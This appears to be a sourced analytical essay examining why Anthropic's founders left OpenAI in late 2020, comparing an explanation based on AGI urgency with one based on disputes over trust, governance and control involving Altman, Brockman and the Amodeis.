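Hindsight may also have changed the founders' accounts. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman after losing confidence in his honesty, though he returned within days. After that, it was easier for anyone who had left earlier to say they had left over trust, and perhaps easier to remember it that way.

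The interviewers' questions probably also explain part of the change. Perry asked the Amodeis about their intention in forming Anthropic, and they talked about what they wanted to build. Chang asked Amodei what he had disagreed with OpenAI about, and he talked about the people he had disagreed with.

### Did anyone say that time was short?

Amodei often talks about how fast AI is moving. He opened the 2024 interview in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* by noting that models had gone from high-school to undergraduate level in a year and were starting to reach PhD level. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), Kantrowitz suggested that Amodei felt urgency because he expected powerful AI sooner than most people did. Amodei agreed, though he saw a 20 or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years. But they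 were discussing why he had become so outspoken in 2025, and his answer does not show how much time he thought he had in 2020.

Amodei has also described a more personal urgency in interviews. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years. Amodei said that this taught him the urgency of solving such problems, and he sees AI as the way to solve the hardest ones in biology. This is a reason to want powerful AI sooner, but he could have acted on it by staying at OpenAI.

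His 2025 answer to the Council on Foreign Relations comes closest to linking scaling with the date of the departure. He said that the group left at the end of 2020, and that in 2019 and 2020 it had been among the first to recognise the scaling laws. Later in the conversation he recalled that in 2019 people like him were predicting that in five years models would earn billions of dollars, help people write code and know as much as humans do.

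If the founders really expected this in 2019, they had good reason to feel hurried by late 2020, when more than one of the five years had passed. But Amodei was speaking in early 2025, when AI companies were already earning billions and models were helping people code, so his memory may have been selective. He also used the forecast to argue that people should believe his current predictions, and did not connect it with the decision to leave.

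None of these interviewers asked why the group left in December 2020 rather than a year earlier or later. Most asked Amodei about leaving or founding the company, which gave him a chance to discuss the timing, but each time he talked about something else. This is only modest evidence against the urgency explanation, because people asked why they quit a job seldom explain why they chose that month.

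## How far does the quarrel over trust and control explain the departure?

Journalists have documented the quarrels at OpenAI far better than anyone has documented the founders' forecasts of AGI. Four investigations from 2025 and 2026 describe disputes that began in 2017 and ended with Dario and Daniela Amodei unwilling to keep working under Altman and Brockman. Together, these accounts make a strong case for the governance explanation. OpenAI had promised to put humanity's interests ahead of its own, but only its leaders could make it keep that promise. Over three years the Amodeis came to believe that those leaders broke agreements, hid things from them and would trade safeguards for money. If so, any safety work they did at OpenAI would last only as long as Altman wanted it to.

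### Four investigations

Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, traces the split to a disagreement about how dangerous AI might be. Hao has reported on AI since 2018 and is one of the few journalists to have had access to OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. An Atlantic article adapted from the book drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*

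The Wall Street Journal report in To Vima, by Hagey and Berber Jin, has the most detail about personal quarrels. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the companies' leaders, but do not say how many.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026. They spoke to more than a hundred people, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. In StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), a podcast transcript, Marantz said they had also read notes Dario Amodei had kept and the memos Sutskever sent to OpenAI's board before it dismissed Altman in 2023. They interviewed Altman more than a dozen times.

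Roose's article in The Atlantic, which draws on 150 interviews and internal emails, is the most useful source on contracts and customers. Summaries of it by 龙 and 量子位 differ in places.

These four accounts overlap too much to count as independent confirmation. Only a few people attended the key meetings, and some of them probably spoke to more than one reporter. According to 龙, Amodei began to record the times he thought Altman had misled him, and Farrow and Marantz read notes of his. Notes from the time are better evidence than memories, but these come from one side of the quarrel, and someone recording another person's lies will tend to find more of them. Farrow also told WNYC Studios that Altman's rivals had been spreading damaging claims about him that months of checking did not support. Hostile stories about Altman evidently spread easily, so two matching reports of the same episode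 may both come from one person.

### Layoffs and the offer to governments, 2017

Amodei and Brockman disagreed about AI before they were colleagues. In early 2016 Brockman used to visit the San Francisco house that the Amodeis shared with Karnofsky. One day, Hagey and Jin report, he argued there that the makers of such a powerful technology had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman later saw this as a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, but Amodei still joined OpenAI a few months after the argument.

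The first serious grievance was about layoffs. By 2017 one of OpenAI's early projects, which aimed to train AI to play games and use computers as people do, was going badly. Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10 and 20% of its 60 staff, one after another. One of those dismissed later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings needlessly cruel, and they turned him against Brockman and Sutskever, who had drawn up the list. The firings had no obvious connection with safety.

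That autumn Amodei hired an adviser on ethics and policy. In a presentation to OpenAI's leaders, the adviser suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate with one another and then with the US government, and that this might lead to an international agreement on advanced AI. Musk was withdrawing at the time, and OpenAI needed money. According to Hagey and Jin, the presentation gave Brockman the idea of raising it by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the balance between them. Those powers include Russia and China, and Amodei thought that selling AGI to them was "tantamount to treason".

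Roose's sources called this the "Countries Plan", and five people told him about it. According to 龙's summary, Brockman and Sutskever devised it together as an auction of rights to OpenAI's future technology. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from any private company because of its military importance, so OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money for research. 量子位 says the plan got worse in stages: it began as an international consortium that would develop AGI jointly and share the benefits, and turned into a scheme in which the United States, China, Russia and others would pay to compete for early access.

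In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to oppose the plan. He argued that it would make an arms race worse, might lead to human rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Others objected too. Farrow told WNYC Studios that people had threatened to quit over the plan, and that one of them called it insane.

OpenAI's spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. According to StationLM, Brockman denies that he meant to hold an auction and remembers a more cooperative scheme. Marantz said nobody disputes that some version of the plan existed. He added that people at OpenAI apparently pitched it to at least one outside investor. He had also heard of a version modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which every major power would have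 equally strong AI.

The two sides may be describing nearly the same proposal. If governments pay to join a consortium and its members get to use AGI first, people can fairly call the arrangement either a collaboration or a sale. The two sides still disagree about whether the governments were supposed to bid against one another.

Amodei was willing to accept some arrangements that would give governments access to AGI. Z Finance reports that in 2018 he proposed that OpenAI's for-profit business give access only to companies and governments that respected democracy and human rights. Other managers thought OpenAI was in no position to judge who met that standard, and the proposal failed. So in both years the argument was about who should have AGI and on what terms, and everyone involved assumed that OpenAI might have AGI to give.

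### Altman's two promises, 2018

Most of Amodei's early complaints were about Brockman and Sutskever, and at first he saw Altman as the solution. When Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei met and agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay as long as neither man was in charge, and Altman promised that neither would be.

Amodei soon learned of a second promise. In a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman said that he and Sutskever had Altman's permission to remove him if they thought he was running OpenAI badly. Hagey and Jin write that Amodei felt this conflicted with what Altman had promised him. They include no reply from Altman.

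Altman had, at the least, let each side believe it had the stronger guarantee. Amodei had asked for the promise because he wanted to keep Brockman and Sutskever from power, and people who can dismiss the chief executive have a good deal of power over him. Altman might have argued that the promises were still compatible, since Brockman and Sutskever would not be running OpenAI from day to day.

### Who would run the language project

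The next fight was over the most promising research at OpenAI. After Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT models, Brockman wanted to work on them. Dario Amodei, then research director, did not want him involved in the project at all. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei for him. Daniela Amodei, who was leading the project with Radford, also turned Brockman down. When Altman asked her whether there was any way for Brockman to join, she offered to resign as the project's head rather than accept him. Altman asked her to stay.

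Dario Amodei then listed the reasons for excluding Brockman at a staff meeting. One was that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. This mortified Radford, who felt the executives were using his preferences in their own fight. Altman and Brockman gave in.

The Amodeis won this dispute completely, and Hagey and Jin do not mention a safety reason for it. Amodei may have had one, because if he expected language models to lead to AGI, he had reason to care who controlled them. But a manager who simply disliked a difficult colleague would have behaved in much the same way.

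Some of the other complaints in the same report were about status. Amodei told people that Altman played down his role. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, on a podcast when Amodei had done more of the work on it. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that the slide was for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about.

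When Altman agreed to promote Amodei in 2019, the email to the board said that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that he had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The second condition suggests that Altman had complaints of his own about Amodei.

### The Microsoft contract, 2019

OpenAI's charter promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Helping might well mean a merger, which a powerful enough investor could block. So when OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no veto over a future takeover of OpenAI.

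The contract did not give Amodei what he wanted, and summaries of Roose's article disagree about what Altman told him. According to 龙, Altman said that Microsoft had refused, but Amodei was convinced that Altman had either given way to close the deal or never raised the matter, and had then lied about it. According to 量子位, Altman promised to address the matter, failed to get it into the contract, and let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman told Roose that he did not remember the dispute.

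The contract could show whether Microsoft had a veto, but not what Altman told Amodei in private. One man has made an accusation about that conversation, and the other says he doesn't remember it. Hao also lists Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal among the things that alarmed Amodei, so Roose is not the only source for the grievance.

This dispute is the most central to the governance explanation. The charter's promise was OpenAI's main safeguard against a race, and OpenAI's leaders may have signed a contract that would let an investor stop them from keeping that promise. In 2019 Amodei wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary, because commercial pressure could later override it.

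### Accusations, reviews and a longer list, 2020

A few months after Amodei's promotion, Altman called him and Daniela into a conference room. He accused them of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and the siblings denied it. Altman said another senior executive had told him this. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named the executive as his source, and the Amodeis began to shout at him.

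Hagey and Jin tell the story this way, and Farrow gave WNYC Studios nearly the same account, except that in his version Altman accused the siblings more generally of being too political and working against him. If the story is true, it is the clearest example of Altman contradicting himself in front of witnesses. But his suspicion had some basis. Kaplan had already raised the idea of a new company in 2019, and by 2020 the siblings were gathering an inner circle with its own private Slack channels. That is different from organising complaints to the board, but Altman would have been right to sense that something was going on.

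In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman wrote Daniela Amodei a long review accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her own way. He showed it to Altman first, who called it "tough but fair". She answered it point by point, and the argument grew so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

Her procedures may have been safety measures, since 量子位 says she clashed repeatedly with Brockman, Murati and other managers over safety. Someone who requires colleagues to wait for approval can see the rule as caution while those colleagues see it as a power grab, and both can be right.

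The quarrel over GPT-3's customers came after Microsoft's 2019 investment. 量子位 places it before, but GPT-3 did not exist in 2019, and OpenAI offered it to outside testers only in 2020. Amodei was worried about misuse and asked Altman which customers were approved to try the model, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a longer list of approved customers, which Altman had not mentioned. He suspected that OpenAI's leaders had bypassed the review process to speed up the business.

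Neither summary of Roose's article gives Altman's explanation. Innocent explanations are possible, such as an out-of-date file or a second list that the sales staff kept. Someone who already trusted Altman would probably have assumed one of them.

Also in 2020, Altman met the rapper Kanye West and suggested letting him test GPT-3. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award. Clark objected and blocked the idea. The episode is minor, but it shows that the cautious side could still win an argument that year, and it is one of the few in which a founder other than the Amodeis opposed Altman directly.

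### The case against the Amodeis

People who stayed at OpenAI say Amodei was the one who wanted power. According to Z Finance, seven people who had worked with him told The Information that he kept trying to gain more control over the technology while he was in charge of safety. A former executive said that the safety team felt like a priesthood. One former colleague told Roose that Amodei often announced that OpenAI must do something because it was morally right, which ended the discussion because anyone who disagreed seemed not to care about safety. Some OpenAI employees still describe the siblings as power-hungry and eager to show off their virtue, and call them hypocrites for warning about AI while speeding up the race to build it.

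Amodei was not an easy colleague, even in friendly accounts. People who had worked with him told The New York Times that he was extremely stubborn, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese report on the newspaper's profile of him. After arguments he sometimes went to the office library and watched YouTube videos to calm down. One person who had talked with him about OpenAI told Roose that there was a new crisis every day, and that if Amodei did not lose his temper, Altman would do something crazy within 24 hours. That person was defending Amodei, but if one executive had to lose his temper to restrain another, the company had governance problems on both sides.

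Altman accepts part of the criticism of him. He told Farrow and Marantz that he had at times been too much of a people pleaser and too averse to conflict, and that he would work on it. After more than a year of reporting, Farrow was inclined to agree, and thought Altman less Machiavellian than some critics do.

A wish to please people would explain the two promises of 2018 quite well. Altman could have told Amodei what he wanted to hear, and then done the same for Brockman and Sutskever, without planning to deceive anyone. This explanation is kinder to Altman, but it would not have helped Amodei much. Amodei wanted commitments that would hold when investors put pressure on Altman, and Altman could not have given them if he agreed with whoever he was talking to.

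Altman's defenders can also point to an investigation that cleared him, which OpenAI commissioned after his dismissal and return in 2023, as The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* notes. An outside law firm, WilmerHale, carried it out but never wrote a report, according to Marantz. The investigation was about the 2023 dismissal, so we learn very little from it about what Altman said to Amodei between 2018 and 2020.

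### Governance, culture and power

The Decoder read the Journal's account as good evidence both that safety drove the founders out and that the split "ran deeper than ideology". The table sorts the disputes to help separate these two explanations. Governance covers who makes decisions and whether they keep their commitments, culture covers how people treat one another, and power includes credit. The last column indicates whether each dispute would have mattered much to someone who thought AGI was several decades away.

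| Dispute | Date | Mainly about | Important if AGI were distant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 2017 | Culture | Yes |
| AGI access for governments | 2017 | Governance | Much less |
| Altman's two promises | 2018 | Governance and power | Yes, as a breach of trust |
| Brockman and the language project | About 2018 | Power | Yes |
| Publicity and the Obama meeting | 2018 to 2019 | Power | Yes |
| Microsoft and the charter's promise | 2019 | Governance | Much less |
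| Accusation of plotting | Early 2020 | Power | Yes |
| Written reviews | March 2020 | Culture and power | Yes |
| GPT-3 customer list | 2020 | Governance | Yes, because people could misuse GPT-3 itself |

Some of these labels are debatable, but most of the disputes could have happened at a company that had nothing to do with AI. A vice president who has shouted at the chief executive, thinks the president is reckless and feels cheated of credit has enough reason to resign, whatever their views on AGI. By this measure, the governance explanation could account for the Amodeis' departure on its own.

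The quarrel explains less well why the other five founders left. Apart from Clark's objection to West and the layoff of one future co-founder, the reports describe few personal clashes between them and OpenAI's leaders. They had all worked under the Amodeis, so loyalty may have been enough to make them leave. But loyal colleagues often stay behind for a year or two, or look for a safer job, and these five gave up good positions together for a company with no money. They probably thought more was at stake than how Altman had treated their boss.

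### Would distrust have mattered as much if AGI seemed distant?

Hao gives the most direct account of how distrust of Altman was connected to fear of AI. The founders disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously, so he saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as "alarming, immoral behavior that could jeopardize the fate of humanity". Someone else might have seen an ordinary Silicon Valley executive. Marantz made a similar point about his own work in StationLM, saying that he would not have been so interested in these faults in the head of a shoe company.

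Hao also explains that OpenAI's safety staff commonly judged a risk by multiplying its probability by the size of the harm, as effective altruists do. Many of the staff belonged to that movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. For someone who thought there was one chance in a hundred that Altman would control AGI, his dishonesty would be a problem at work and a small worry about the future. If they put the chance at one in three, it would outweigh almost everything else about the job. Amodei has said that he is not an effective altruist, though he agrees with some of the movement's ideas, and a person can find this reasoning persuasive without doing the calculation.

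This reasoning depends on when AGI arrives as well as how dangerous it is. Altman's honesty would hardly matter to someone who believed that AGI might end civilisation but was fifty years away, because somebody else would be running OpenAI by then, if it still existed. Altman's character could threaten humanity only if he was likely to be in charge when AGI arrived, which in 2020 meant within perhaps ten or twenty years. The distrust that Hao describes therefore includes a belief that AGI was fairly near, though not necessarily two or three years away.

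The dispute with Microsoft depends on timing in the same way. A veto over a merger matters only if another laboratory might get close to AGI while the contract is in force. The Countries Plan makes sense only if governments would pay for AGI before it exists, and it is frightening only if OpenAI might build it. Amodei also made his most serious accusations against colleagues in these two disputes, alleging treason over the Countries Plan and a lie about a safeguard in the Microsoft deal.

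The arguments over GPT-3's testers, by contrast, were about how fast to release a product. Someone with no opinion about AGI could still want to go slowly because of the harm GPT-3 might already do. Amodei cared about harm from both GPT-3 and AGI, so his wish for a slower release is weak evidence of how soon he expected AGI.

An anonymous source who often talked to the co-founders when they left told The Information that opposition to OpenAI, and above all to Altman, held the group together. According to Z Finance, the source recalled a group of adults saying in earnest that Altman was going to bring about the end of the world, and added that this had turned out to be a very productive rallying cry. This is a secondhand memory, and perhaps a slightly mocking one. If it is accurate, the founders did not separate their opposition to Altman from their worries about AI.

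Sutskever's case is a partial test, because he expected as much from scaling as Amodei did but stayed at OpenAI in 2020. He had less reason to leave, since he was one of the two people Amodei had wanted to keep out of power and, according to Roose, had helped to devise the Countries Plan. Three years later he told three board members that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", and the board dismissed Altman soon afterwards. Sutskever's faith in scaling was not enough to turn him against Altman until he also distrusted him. The comparison is imperfect because AI had also advanced a great deal by 2023, and AGI must have seemed closer.

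Amodei's bargaining also suggests that trust and control mattered in his departure. In 2018 he agreed to stay at OpenAI in return for a promise about who would be in charge. In 2019 he considered going to DeepMind, but he also asked for a promotion and got one. In late 2020 he again named conditions for staying, and Altman would not meet them. Each time he asked for authority or for a limit on someone else's. Fear that AGI was near could have been a reason to keep accepting such bargains, because OpenAI had the best language models and an executive there could influence what happened to them. That fear became a reason to leave once he stopped believing Altman would honor the bargains.

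## Why did the break come in late 2020?

Dario Amodei had believed in scaling since at least 2017 and had distrusted some of OpenAI's leaders for about as long, but he stayed until December 2020. So one of these motives must have grown stronger during his last eighteen months there, or something must have made it easier to leave.

### An idea from 2019

In 2019 Amodei thought about moving to DeepMind, and Kaplan suggested that they start a company instead. 龙 and 量子位 both give that year, but both summarise Roose's article, so they count as a single source for the date. In 龙's version, Kaplan's reason was that they and OpenAI's leaders wanted different things. In 量子位's version, he said Amodei might as well start his own company if he would feel uneasy wherever he went. Neither version includes a warning that AGI was close.

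If the year is right, Kaplan suggested starting a company at least five months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3. In that case, the founders did not get the idea from GPT-3, though it may have led them to act on it. Kaplan was already working on the scaling laws, so he may have expected something like GPT-3 when he made the suggestion.

DeepMind would have suited Amodei in some ways. It had Google's money and chips, and he had worked at Google before. According to *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a digest of Roose's book for the news site Axios, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, imagined a laboratory governed by scientists and world leaders that would show its work to the public only after solving the big problems. That plan was more cautious than OpenAI's. But Hassabis was deeply sceptical of the scaling laws, so Amodei might have had to give up some of his research programme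 to work for him.

Someone who thought very little time was left would have had good reason to choose DeepMind, where he could have started work at once. A new company would first have to find money, staff and hardware. In 2019, Amodei neither joined DeepMind nor started a company. He asked for a promotion at OpenAI, got it in November, and stayed for another year.

Neither summary makes clear whether he considered DeepMind before or after the promotion. If it was before, OpenAI had kept him by giving him something he wanted, as it had in 2018; otherwise, the promotion had stopped satisfying him within weeks.

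The extra year is a problem for the urgency explanation, because a company founded in late 2019 would have had a year's head start on Anthropic. One answer is that the founders stayed until they had the results from GPT-3. Amodei's team could train it only with OpenAI's compute, and it would show them whether the scaling curve continued.

### GPT-3 goes on sale

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for about nine months for fear that people would misuse it. It shared GPT-3 much faster, publishing the research paper at the end of May 2020 and announcing an API about two weeks later. The API let other companies' software send text to the model and get a reply. OpenAI argued that this was a fairly safe way to share a model, because it could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not take back a model that people had downloaded.

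Once OpenAI had an API, somebody had to approve each customer, which gave the safety staff a new kind of decision to argue about. The dispute over the longer customer list came out of this process and could not have happened in 2019, when OpenAI had no customers. According to 量子位, the dispute raised questions about where the extra customers had come from, who had approved them, and why the safety team did not know about them.

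In September 2020 Microsoft announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other companies could still use the API, but only Microsoft could have the model itself and build it into its own products. OpenAI's safety staff could object to an API customer but presumably had much less say over what Microsoft did with its own copy. Amodei had argued in 2019 that commercial pressure might override progress on safety, and to him the licence was an obvious example.

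The date also fits well, since To Vima places the formation of the breakaway group "toward the end of 2020", soon after the licence. But none of the detailed accounts of the split names the licence as the trigger, so the case for it rests mostly on the order of events. The Financial Times attributed the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment, which could include the licence and many other disputes.

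Hao adds a reason why commerce might have upset this group in particular. In *Gods and Demons* she writes that much of what later made OpenAI successful, including scaling laws, code generation and training on human feedback, had begun as safety work. The founders had done a good deal of this research. Many people who worried about AI came to feel that OpenAI was taking their work and using it against their values. But Hao is describing a feeling that spread after the split, and she does not say how many of the founders had it in 2020.

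The start of work on GPT-4 was also a natural deadline for leaving. 龙 reports that Amodei became increasingly certain that he would not stay to develop the model. A team that started on it would be committed for a year or more, and OpenAI would own the finished model. Fear of what GPT-4 could do would have been a reason to leave before the work began, but so would mere unwillingness to build it for Altman.

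The founders still had more time than they might have thought. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, twenty months after they left. Losing so many senior researchers may have caused part of that delay, but it seems unlikely that December 2020 was their last chance to leave.

### The bargaining

Before he left, Amodei gave Altman a list of conditions for staying. The most important, according to 量子位, was that his safety team could block any new product release. OpenAI refused, and the talks broke down.

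To Vima reports that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei reportedly said that he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

Altman's refusal is easy to understand. With a veto over products and his own line to the board, Amodei would have been close to a second chief executive, only months after OpenAI had started selling products. Karnofsky, Amodei's brother-in-law, also sat on the board. Colleagues who already thought the Amodeis wanted power would have taken the proposal as proof. But someone who believed that Altman misled people would want this arrangement, because he could then inform the board directly instead of relying on Altman to do it.

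The conditions are some of the best evidence about Amodei's motives, since people tend to ask for what would solve their problem. All three were about who would make decisions and whom he would have to work with. The reports do not mention a demand for more compute for safety research, a limit on the size of GPT-4 or a slower schedule for building it. A veto over releases could have kept a dangerous model away from customers, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from training one. From these conditions, Amodei seems more likely to have lost faith in OpenAI's managers than to have been worried mainly about the speed of progress. The list is probably incomplete, however, because 龙 describes the veto as one of a series of conditions.

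In 2018 and 2019 Amodei had settled for a promise and a promotion. This time he asked for powers he could use without trusting Altman.

### Was he really willing to stay?

While the talks went on, the seven set up a private Slack channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", meaning what you will do if the talks fail. Negotiators prepare one so that they can ask for more, so the channel does not prove that the group had already decided to leave. But its members were discussing recruits, money, GPUs and a name for the company, which suggests that the plan was more than a bargaining tactic.

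龙 writes that Amodei expected Altman to reject the veto and hoped that asking for it would push Altman to compromise. If so, Amodei was bargaining for something less than a full veto, which suggests that he had not yet decided to leave and might have stayed if he had got it.

The accounts differ on the order of events. In 龙's version, Dario Amodei presented his conditions first, and the group hired lawyers only when it was clear that Altman would not meet them. Hagey and Jin first describe the group forming to start its own company, then mention that Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations, and only then describe Altman's visit to the house. They may not have meant this as the exact sequence, but if they did, Dario Amodei was setting conditions for cancelling a plan that six other people had already joined, and those people might have gone without him.

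During his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that described two types of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

The memo makes it hard to argue that Amodei left because he objected to selling AI at all, since a quarter of his ideal company would do that. It suggests a disagreement over priorities, which could have existed even between people who trusted each other completely. Hagey and Jin don't mention how soon AGI would come in their short summary of the memo. The memo was long, so they could easily have left out a forecast, but they chose to report what it said about the kind of company that should build AGI.

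### The terms of the divorce

The group called its separation from OpenAI "The Divorce". The agreement gave the departing team a few weeks to hire the OpenAI employees it wanted. After that, Anthropic could not recruit from OpenAI for a year. The team could take some internal research documents, though 龙 does not say which. Both sides promised not to disparage each other.

These terms fit a group that wanted to start quickly. The documents would save it from repeating some work, and the hiring window would give it a trained staff almost at once. In return it gave up the right to criticise OpenAI in public, a surprising concession from people who reportedly thought Altman might end the world. They seem to have decided that building their own laboratory would do more good than warning people about OpenAI.

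The two sides may simply have wanted to avoid a lawsuit. Companies and departing executives often agree on terms like these for that reason, and a start-up with no money would have wanted a lawsuit even less than OpenAI did. The one-year limit on recruiting was also a serious drawback for anyone in a hurry, because OpenAI employed many of the people who knew how to train large language models.

The rejected name, Sparrow Systems, is better evidence of how the founders thought about time. 量子位 traces it to the fable that opens *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of very capable AI. Some sparrows decide that an owl would be a useful servant and fly off to find an owl egg. Two or three stay behind to work out how to tame an owl. They find this very hard without an owl to practise on, and they fear the others will come back with an egg before they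 have an answer.

The founders seriously considered the name but gave it up because somebody else owned the web domain. They could have been drawn to it by the general message about control in Bostrom's fable, which was famous among people who worked on AI safety. People leaving OpenAI could also easily have identified with the sparrows who stayed to study taming and worried about running out of time, but the fable gives no estimate of when the egg will arrive.

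### Two sets of predictions

If urgency drove the timing, we would expect something in 2020 to have made powerful AI look closer, and the founders to have valued speed over control. If lost trust drove it, the event that finally prompted them to leave should be something OpenAI's leaders did or refused to do. The table compares these expectations with what the reports describe.

| | If urgency set the date | If lost trust set the date | What the reports describe |
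|---|---|---|---|
| Event just before the break | A result that made AGI look closer | A broken promise or a refusal | GPT-3 in May, then the API, the Microsoft licence and finally Altman's refusal |
| Earlier times when Amodei nearly left | After jumps in what models could do | After quarrels | 2017, after the plan to sell AGI; 2019, the year of both GPT-2 and the Microsoft contract |
| Concessions that might have kept him | More compute for safety work, or a slower schedule | Powers that did not depend on Altman's word | A veto, a direct line to the board, no work with Brockman |
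| Leaving an OpenAI they trusted | Quite possible, if they thought it was preparing too slowly | Unlikely | Amodei gave reasons for both answers in later interviews |

Amodei nearly left OpenAI in 2017, before it had released any GPT model. He already believed in scaling, but he reportedly wanted to leave because of a plan to sell AGI to governments. He then stayed through GPT-1 and GPT-2, both of which strengthened his belief. So his growing faith in scaling was not enough to make him leave, and he had wanted to leave before OpenAI had much to show from scaling.

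Distrust on its own was not enough to make Amodei leave either. He stayed through the layoffs, the conflicting promises and the Microsoft contract, and by 2020 he had worked for about three years under leaders he distrusted. Both explanations are therefore incomplete without something new in 2020.

If urgency drove the timing, GPT-3 is the obvious candidate for what triggered it. Amodei linked his group's confidence in scaling to GPT-3 when he spoke to Fortune, and it would have raised the 50% odds he remembers giving in 2019. A person can live with a threat he thinks is 50% likely and then act when it looks more like 80%. The resignations came seven months after the GPT-3 paper, which is about how long it might take to recruit a team and negotiate an exit.

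Amodei's favourite historical comparison gives this some support. VandeHei writes that he used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and that he has likened himself to Leo Szilard. Szilard was the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to keep it secret. Once others knew how to make a bomb, he helped persuade the American government to build one before Nazi Germany did. The papers on scaling laws and GPT-3 could have created a similar urgency in 2020, since they showed every rich laboratory in the world what to try next.

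But VandeHei does not say Amodei was making this comparison in 2020. He also says it is unclear whether the reckless people Amodei wants to beat are in China or at OpenAI. If Amodei meant Altman, the comparison supports both explanations, because he would have been hurrying to beat a man he distrusted.

More of the possible triggers involve lost trust. The accusation of plotting, the written reviews, the customer list and the refused conditions all date from 2020. The refusal is the strongest candidate because the accounts connect it directly with the decision to leave. In 龙's version, the group hired lawyers after the refusal, and in 量子位's, the talks ended over it. No account connects a particular capability of GPT-3 with the decision in the same way.

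Comparing the evidence for distrust with the evidence for urgency is somewhat unfair, because reporters can ask people in the room about a shouting match, but no one else can observe a person's belief that AGI is five years away. The disputes were also partly about AGI, so urgency was part of the distrust.

Amodei's offer to stay at OpenAI under a different reporting line is harder to square with the view that urgency drove the timing. If he wanted a dedicated organisation because there was no time to lose, he had no reason to make that offer. He may instead have thought that time was short but that OpenAI was still the best place to be, provided he had enough control. In that case the urgency was real, but Altman could probably have delayed his departure by agreeing to his terms.

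It seems more likely than not that Amodei would have stayed at OpenAI to build GPT-4 if he had trusted its leaders and had a say over the model's release. He said in 2026 that disagreements over safety alone would not have been enough reason to leave, and his willingness to consider DeepMind in 2019 suggests that he did not need a company of his own at that point. However, the 2022 explanation, that the founders wanted an organisation devoted to a single research bet, implies that the group might have left even an OpenAI it trusted. So does the 75/25 memo, because an honest OpenAI could still have chosen to spend most of its effort on products. Much less is known about the other six founders, and Kaplan had been thinking about a company for a year.

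### Money, people and the pandemic

Some of the timing may have depended on what the group could show investors rather than on either belief. When Kaplan made his suggestion in 2019, the group had GPT-2, and its scaling laws were still unpublished. By the end of 2020, it could show investors GPT-3 and the published laws, so it was asking them to pay for a larger version of something that already worked. It had its first funding within about five months of leaving.

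GPT-3 also affected donors. *Gods and Demons* reports that funding for AI safety research from donors close to effective altruism rose above $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Hao attributes the rise partly to a spreading belief that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had made the danger more urgent. So urgency may have helped set the date by making donors more willing to give, even if the founders were in no greater hurry.

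The rise came after the founders left, however, so it could have influenced them only if they saw it coming. They were in a good position to do so, because Karnofsky's philanthropy had worked since 2011 with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whom Anthropic named among the investors in its first round. That connection already existed in 2019, when nobody started a company, but the group did not yet have GPT-3.

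Kaplan's plan may also have lacked the people in 2019. It only made sense if several senior researchers left together, and each would take less of a risk if the others came too. Such a group can take a long time to assemble, and it leaves when the last person it needs agrees. Amodei already had a circle at OpenAI, which colleagues called "the pandas". But according to 龙, he didn't have all seven co-founders, counting himself, until 2020. If so, he could not have carried out the plan in 2019 even if he had wanted to.

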